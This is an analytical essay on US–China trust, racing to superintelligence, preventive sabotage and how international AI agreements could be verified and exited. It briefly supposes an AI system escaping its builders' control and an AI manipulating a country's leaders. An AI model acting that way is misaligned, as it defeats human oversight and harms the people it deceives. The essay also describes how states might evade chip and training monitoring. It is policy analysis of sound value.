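In most of Rosato's cases, a state has little to fear from a rival that really is benign. Superintelligence is different because even a well-meaning government could lose control of a system it built. The United States could therefore be certain that China means well and still have reason to worry about whether China can keep such a system under control.

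The same danger gives a hostile government a selfish reason to hold back, because it would not survive the disaster either. The United States would then need to know whether Chinese leaders believe in the danger and how much risk they would accept. Those beliefs are also private, but leaders have less reason to hide them than to hide a plan of attack. They might exaggerate their fears to persuade a rival to slow down, so their statements alone would not be enough evidence.

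*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) models the choice between racing and pausing. It assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and varies how bad the catastrophe is relative to the value of a safe victory. If the catastrophe is bad enough, both states pause out of self-interest, without needing to trust each other. If they care less about the catastrophe than about losing, both race, especially when they are evenly matched. Between these cases, the states may face a trust dilemma, or the leader may pause while the laggard tries to overtake it.

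*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model, in which a state's decision to deploy the technology does not depend on how bad the disaster would be, because waiting does not make the disaster less likely. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, waiting keeps the peace, so states have more reason to wait when war would be more destructive.

The two models differ on what a pause achieves. If China is certain to go ahead, an American pause cannot prevent a Chinese accident, and the bleak result is plausible. If China might stop when the United States does, the severity of the disaster matters again. Deciding which case applies requires evidence about how China would respond to American restraint, rather than a general rule that intentions are unknowable.

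### Uncertainty about capabilities

The claim that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage is about capabilities, so a government could be wrong about it even if it knew China's intentions perfectly. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about how dangerous this uncertainty is. They discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but some of their arguments extend to superintelligence.

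James Fearon argues in his chapter that getting to AGI first would not let a state conquer a nuclear power or coerce it on vital interests. The rival could still destroy that state's cities. It could disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, use decoys, or smuggle weapons past a missile shield. Even a brilliant plan for a disarming strike would depend on a huge number of things going right in an operation that nobody could rehearse in full.

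If Fearon is right, coming second is bad but survivable, and the trust threshold is much lower. The argument is persuasive for AI that speeds up familiar kinds of military research, but weaker for a system far beyond human ability, whose methods people may be unable to foresee. Fearon admits having no good answer to an AI that could manipulate a country's leaders, although by then other problems might matter more than nuclear strategy.

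Sarah Kreps thinks the uncertain period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous. States can count missile silos by satellite, but much of a country's progress in AI is hidden in code, data and private computer clusters, so states may misjudge one another and assume the worst. Kreps therefore argues that faster development could be safer, as long as rivals can track it through published tests and signs of how much computing power each side is using.

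That condition is hard to reconcile with a race, which gives both sides reasons for secrecy. Miles Brundage objects in the same volume that competition already leads companies to cut corners. Three leading developers have policies that allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do. Brundage's point is a strong objection to Kreps's proposal, because seeing a rival's progress more clearly helps little if both sides are moving too fast to make their systems safe.

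Karl Mueller adds that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do. A government that wrongly expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may attack just as readily as one that is right. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) likewise warn in *Against racing to AGI* that the mere impression that a rival could disable nuclear forces might undermine deterrence, and that a race would leave less time to calm a crisis. So boasting about a coming decisive advantage is dangerous even if the advantage never arrives.

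### The case for preventive sabotage

Distrust of a rival can also justify stopping it from building superintelligence at all. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a deterrence system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the proposal, also titled *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state that builds superintelligence can threaten its rivals if it keeps control of it and endangers everyone if it loses control. Its rivals therefore have a reason to intervene, perhaps starting with cyberattacks.

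In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to critics by defending the view that a capable state would not stand by while a rival's AI project threatened its survival. They also write that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". This is close to Rosato's premise, but they use it to argue for deterring every state from racing. If China reasoned the same way, an American race would make American data centres a target. The same distrust can thus support either building superintelligence first or preventing anyone from building it, which suggests that the choice between them depends mostly on other assumptions.

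In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps. He puts a 70 per cent probability on China expecting to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks it 60 per cent likely that it would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage. If it did so, he thinks it 60 per cent likely that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The probability of all three is about 25 per cent. The figures are personal estimates, but they show that a series of steps can be unlikely as a whole even when each step is plausible.

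Critics doubt each step. China might expect to catch up by copying or stealing American advances, which would give it less reason to attack. It might also fear nuclear escalation. AI tends to improve gradually, so there may be no obvious moment to strike, and the United States could spread its computing over many sites or move it underground. Delaney answers that a state can start with small attacks and escalate, revealing its limits as it goes. That could work, but each attack would give the victim a reason to retaliate. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over an activity that still looks harmless, though they think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

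The United States could instead try to persuade China that it would not misuse a lead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how it could do this and find that many of the usual costly signals would fail. A state planning to crush its rivals with superintelligence has more to gain than a benign state from avoiding a preventive attack, so it would make any sacrifice that a benign state would make. A state's intentions might also change once it had superintelligence, which is an extreme version of Rosato's argument about future intentions.

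They see more promise in costs that the United States would bear only if it broke its word, such as losing assets held in escrow, although winning the race might be worth more than any sum it could lose. Partial reassurance might still be enough. China may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will gain one, or that the United States would use it to destroy China's independence. American restraint then only has to make attacking look worse to China than not attacking, which takes much less than making China confident of American goodwill.

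### Evidence about China

Scholars disagree about China's broader aims. David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan analysed some 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping for "What Does China Want?" (2025), which began a dispute in *International Security* that lasted into 2026. They concluded that China is a status quo power, concerned mainly with its borders, sovereignty, foreign trade and regime stability. Rush Doshi's *The Long Game* (2021), which also draws on Communist Party texts, describes a decades-long strategy to displace the United States, first in Asia and then globally.

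A pessimist would say that the evidence fits both benign and hostile plans. Public speeches are weak evidence, because a government planning to replace the United States would also deny it. Texts written for party officials are better evidence, since misleading those officials would make it harder to carry out the leadership's policy. But even a reliable account of China's general aims would not show what it would do with superintelligence, a power that no state has ever had.

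There is better evidence on the narrower question of whether China is racing. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that it is "far from clear" that the United States and China are in a race to superintelligence. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they think China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to get there first. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that American actors have constructed almost all of the story that China is racing for lasting dominance, and they note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry.

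Official Chinese statements mostly fit this reading. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI, and the government's "AI Plus" plan the following month focused on spreading AI through industry and public services. But Eddie Wu, the head of the technology company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence, which Roussel and colleagues report is backed by more than $53 billion. Alibaba's roadmap is not government policy, though the government could quickly adopt the same goal.

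China could easily stage its official statements, but it would have more trouble faking the absence of a large secret programme. Yet its restraint may come more from doubt than from goodwill. Delaney notes that influential people there seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they changed their minds, China might start racing without becoming more hostile. Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could itself prompt China to start racing.

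### Chip exports and Copeland's theory

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, partly to keep its lead. It has also repeatedly loosened the rules, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship H200 chips under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take the loosening as a sign that Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture either.

Copeland's books of 2000 and 2015 predate these controls, so applying them to chips is an inference. Under the trade theory, China's behaviour should depend less on how many chips it can buy now than on how many it expects to be able to buy later. Controls that looked permanent and kept tightening would give it more reason to take risks, especially over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Controls with clear conditions for relaxing them would give it something to lose by fighting.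 Frequently tightening and loosening the controls would be less useful, because Beijing could not rely on concessions that might soon disappear.

Copeland's theory of decline complicates this advice. Selling more chips could help China catch up, and American leaders who expected to fall permanently behind might then become the dangerous party. As China learns to make better chips itself, its dependence will also shrink, and Washington will lose much of its influence. The theory therefore supports predictable limits over a total cut-off or unrestricted sales, but does not determine where to set them.

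### How well officials judge probabilities

All these calculations require officials to estimate the probability of something they cannot observe. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested how well officials make such estimates. The study surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who made 63,130 judgements about how likely various statements were to be true.

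Statements that officials rated 90 per cent likely were true only 57 per cent of the time, and those they rated 10 per cent likely were true 32 per cent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. About two-thirds of the officials scored worse than they would have by answering "50 per cent" to every question.

If judgements about China were equally poor, an official who felt 90 per cent sure of Chinese restraint would meet a confidence threshold of 50 per cent but fall far short of one of 93 per cent. Errors of this size would also be much larger than the gap between a 10 per cent risk of losing control and a 20 per cent risk of being beaten. This supports Rosato's warning about misplaced trust, but people who are 90 per cent sure that China is racing could be just as overconfident.

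Officials also tended to rate a possibility as more likely when the question named it. Friedman asked some of them how likely a statement was to be true and others how likely its opposite was. The two average answers should have added up to 100 per cent, but they came to 110. A government that asks its analysts only whether China is racing may therefore get a more alarming answer than one that also asks whether China is holding back.

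The survey measured quick intuitions, mostly about present facts, and governments have time to judge more carefully. In an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts, Canadian intelligence analysts were too cautious. In Friedman's study, though, participants were even more overconfident in forecasts than in judgements about the present. Reading for two minutes about earlier participants' mistakes reduced their average error score from 0.291 to 0.274, which was still worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering "50 per cent" every time.

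## What verification of an AI agreement can and cannot show

Officials who judge hidden facts this badly need evidence that is easier to interpret. Verification, which means checking whether a party is doing what an agreement requires, can supply some, but only about conduct. Inspectors can count the chips in a Chinese data centre, but they cannot tell whether China's leaders regret signing or what those leaders will want in three years. Even if Rosato is entirely right about intentions, an agreement could be safe as long as the other side would detect a violation early enough to respond.

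### Detection and warning time

Suppose a state secretly starts a forbidden project that will take six months, and its rival has a 30 per cent chance of discovering it each month. The chance that the project stays secret for all six months is 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent, so the chance of discovery is about 88 per cent.

That figure includes discoveries made as late as the last week. A discovery protects the rival only if it leaves enough warning time, which is the time between detecting a violation and the violator gaining a decisive advantage. If the rival needs three months to restart its own programme, the violation must be discovered in the first three months, and the chance of that is 66 per cent. If the rival needs five months, the chance of discovering the violation in time is 30 per cent.

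Timely discovery lowers the trust threshold. In the earlier example where being exploited is worth −100 and a mutual race is worth 1, a state had to be 93 per cent sure of its rival before holding back. Suppose that discovering a violation in time turns exploitation into a mutual race:

| Chance of timely discovery | Trust threshold |
|---|---|
| 0% | 93% |
| 66% | 81% |
| 88% | 60% |
| 99% | 11% |

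Most of the benefit comes at the top of the range, so mediocre verification is little help to a state that fears catastrophe. But the table leaves out deterrence. A state that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat, so its rival can be more confident that it will comply, whatever its motives.

The 88 per cent figure also assumes the same 30 per cent chance of detection every month, however long the project has stayed hidden. But a project that goes undetected in January is probably better hidden than most, so monitors are less likely to find it in February. Monitors may also accuse a compliant state by mistake. If this happens in 2 per cent of months, there is a 70 per cent chance of at least one false accusation within five years. A government that races at the first alarm may wreck a working agreement, but waiting for confirmation leaves it less time to respond if the alarm is real.

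### What inspectors would monitor

Most proposals start with AI chips, because advanced models need thousands of them and few companies can make them. Scher and Thiergart (2024) survey the options in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. They would track chips from the factory onwards rather than rely on finding secret data centres. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting declared sites, counting chips and installing cameras. They could also check roughly where future chips are by timing their responses to servers in known places, though anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its responses.

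Inspectors who find the chips still cannot tell what they are being used for. A data centre could keep a register of its work, and inspectors could rerun samples of that work to check the register. This would leave too few unexplained chip-hours for a forbidden training run. But the reruns need a computing facility that both sides trust, and none exists yet. A simpler method is to limit the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. The groups could still answer users' questions, but they could not easily exchange enough data to train a large model together.

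Spreading a training run across many sites may be the best way to cheat on an agreement. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small data centres too. They think verification is probably feasible, even if governments need it very soon, provided governments allow intrusive access. Most of the methods they survey still needed years of research and development in 2024.

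*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking what a state declares and checking that the state has left nothing out. It proposes six layers of verification for activities that use thousands of chips for several months.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record their own activity | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
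| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides compare data passing between chips with declared uses | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices help check that declared work accounts for all the computing | Specially designed code or data might fool the checks |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | The accomplices may be few and loyal |
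| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

Several weak layers of verification can be more effective together. If six independent layers each had only a 6 per cent chance of exposing a violation in a given month, together they would have a 31 per cent chance. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the first three layers until the technology improves substantially. The other three could provide some assurance with little preparation, but they are less independent of each other. For example, a small, loyal team might defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

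### A draft agreement

MIRI has also drafted a treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require monitoring of any above 10²². The ban would cover new runs on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility.

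A rough calculation shows why the limit is as low as 16 chips. If an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a thousand hidden ones would reach the banned level in about a month, while 16 would need five years. Better algorithms would shorten these times. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, 16 chips could match the original five-year run in about ten weeks.

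For this reason the draft also restricts research, which is much harder to verify than the number of chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have around 5,000 researchers, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and track where they work. They concede that a handful of people exploring a new approach on ordinary computers might go unnoticed.

Challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected secret sites, are a weak point in the draft. A state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council had agreed by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The draft models this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that convention's own council votes to stop it.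 A refusal would still be informative, and Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation.

### Transparency and security

A state may refuse an inspection even if it intends to comply with the agreement. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020) that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state. If no level of openness does both, the states will keep arming even though they would all prefer a deal. They find this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. In Iraq, what inspectors learned about weapons sites could also help an air force choose its targets.

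Inspections of AI facilities could reveal algorithms that a rival could steal and buildings it could bomb. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military AI look nearly identical and AI is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors need deep access to tell civilian from military AI, and that access exposes much more than the item under inspection. Nuclear power has narrower uses, so inspecting a reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

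Vaynman and Volpe overstate their case when they conclude that for AI the security costs of transparency "inevitably" outweigh the benefits of restraint. A sealed device that reports only whether a data centre's work matches its declaration would expose far less than an inspector reading the code, although nobody has yet built one that both governments would trust. The benefits of restraint also vary. They assume that no country will lead for long enough to reshape the international order, but if superintelligence could disempower a rival or escape everyone's control, a government might accept much more exposure to prevent either outcome.

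Katzke and Futerman reply that superintelligence projects should be easier to tell apart from other uses of AI. Size is the most obvious difference. If an agreement banned every training run above a certain size, inspectors would not have to decide which runs were military, and the runs used to train a civilian drone or a hospital's diagnostic software would fall far below the limit.

The reply works best if the agreement is a complete ban. If an agreement allowed companies to train large commercial models, a superintelligence project could look like one of them, or be one, and inspectors would again have to examine the code and data. Falling computing requirements would also make projects harder to distinguish by size. Greater reliance on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks, would have the same effect, because much of that work consists of running the model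 and could take place on loosely connected chips.

Vaynman and Volpe show that states can make military and civilian uses of a technology look different even when the technology doesn't require it. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, the missiles were in remote underground silos for protection, while space rockets stood on open launch pads, so anyone with a satellite could tell them apart. Limits on the connections between chips could similarly make a data centre that serves users physically different from one that can train a frontier model.

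### What a state keeps when it leaves

Even perfect monitoring shows only that a state has complied so far. Rosato argues that intentions can change, and a state that has complied with an agreement could later decide to withdraw from it.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, for example, limited American and Soviet missile defences and allowed either side to leave if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States left in 2002, citing the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states. Soviet spies could not have discovered this decision in 1972, because George W. Bush made it almost three decades later.

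*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a five-year agreement, with a possible two-year extension, that lets a state leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. The withdrawal clause is meant to let members leave in time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement might obtain enough chips to catch up. If no such country existed, Finke would leave the clause out.

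MIRI's draft agreement requires a state to give twelve months' notice before it withdraws. During that year, the state must hand over its monitored chips and chip-making equipment, or permanently disable them, under supervision. If it later tries to build superintelligence, the remaining members may respond with sabotage or military force.

A short notice period lets a member leave quickly if an outsider threatens it, but gives it less time to respond when another member leaves. For the United States and China, the most likely competitors, the other's withdrawal is the greater danger. If China gave four months' notice and kept its data centres, it could begin a large training run the day the notice expired. The United States would have four months plus the length of the run to respond, or less if China had secretly prepared beforehand.

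The draft's rule would provide more time, but it would require a state to destroy its chips just when it has decided to stop cooperating. A promise to do that depends on the state's future intentions as much as its original promise did. Other states might use force to hold a weak country to it, but attacking a nuclear power's data centres could start the war that the agreement was meant to prevent. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and sanctions have not made it give up its weapons.

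States would be safer if they settled what each of them keeps before any of them wants to leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's chip clusters that would permanently shut the clusters down. Each would then have less to fear from the other's withdrawal, but a hacker could trigger the switches, as could a rival that panicked in a crisis. Dismantling the chips and their supply chain at the start would provide the most warning, since a state might need a decade or more to rebuild them. But states would lose many useful civilian services, and they would still have their researchers, their knowledge and any hidden copies of trained models.

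### Which commitments would be costly signals

An agreement can also provide some evidence about motives, if its terms are harder for a hostile state to accept. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). They distinguish four kinds of costly signal:

- *Tying hands* means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
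- *Sunk costs* are paid at the start and cannot be recovered.
- *Instalment costs* continue into the future, as with regular accounting for the use of AI chips.
- *Reducible costs* are paid at the start but can be offset later, as with investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

Interpretable models are useful to almost any government, including one that wants a reliable weapon, so a government's investment in them reveals little about its plans. A public pledge should bind an American president more than a Chinese leader, because the Chinese leader faces no hostile press or opposition party at home, though both have reputations abroad to protect.

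Chip accounting is more promising because it is a serious danger to a state that is cheating but only a nuisance to an honest one. However, a government that plans to comply for five years and then leave gives up little by accepting it. Disabling chips at the start would be better evidence of longer-term intentions, since a state that wants the option of racing ahead quickly would lose the most. It would also leave an honest state exposed if the other side cheated, so the safest way to send this signal may be for both states to disable chips in small, matched steps under inspection.

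### The US–China talks in late 2026

The US and Chinese governments are still far from anything of this kind. Trump and Xi ended their September 2026 summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). They did establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

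The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. Xi's appeal is weak evidence of goodwill, and Trump's position is equally hard to interpret, because the country that is behind has a selfish reason to want limits and the country ahead has one to refuse them. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that new American restrictions on AI chips are also testing the détente.

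After the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such promises may be sincere, but they are very difficult to verify. A drone that needs an officer's approval looks just like one that doesn't, and new software could remove that requirement overnight.

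The incident channel could be more useful. If American monitors noticed a suspicious surge in a Chinese data centre's power use, Washington could ask about it within hours and might avoid treating a false alarm as a violation. Bessent also expected the dialogue to cover methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). American and Chinese teams could start by running the same tests on a model that is already public. This would risk no secrets and show whether they can agree on the results.
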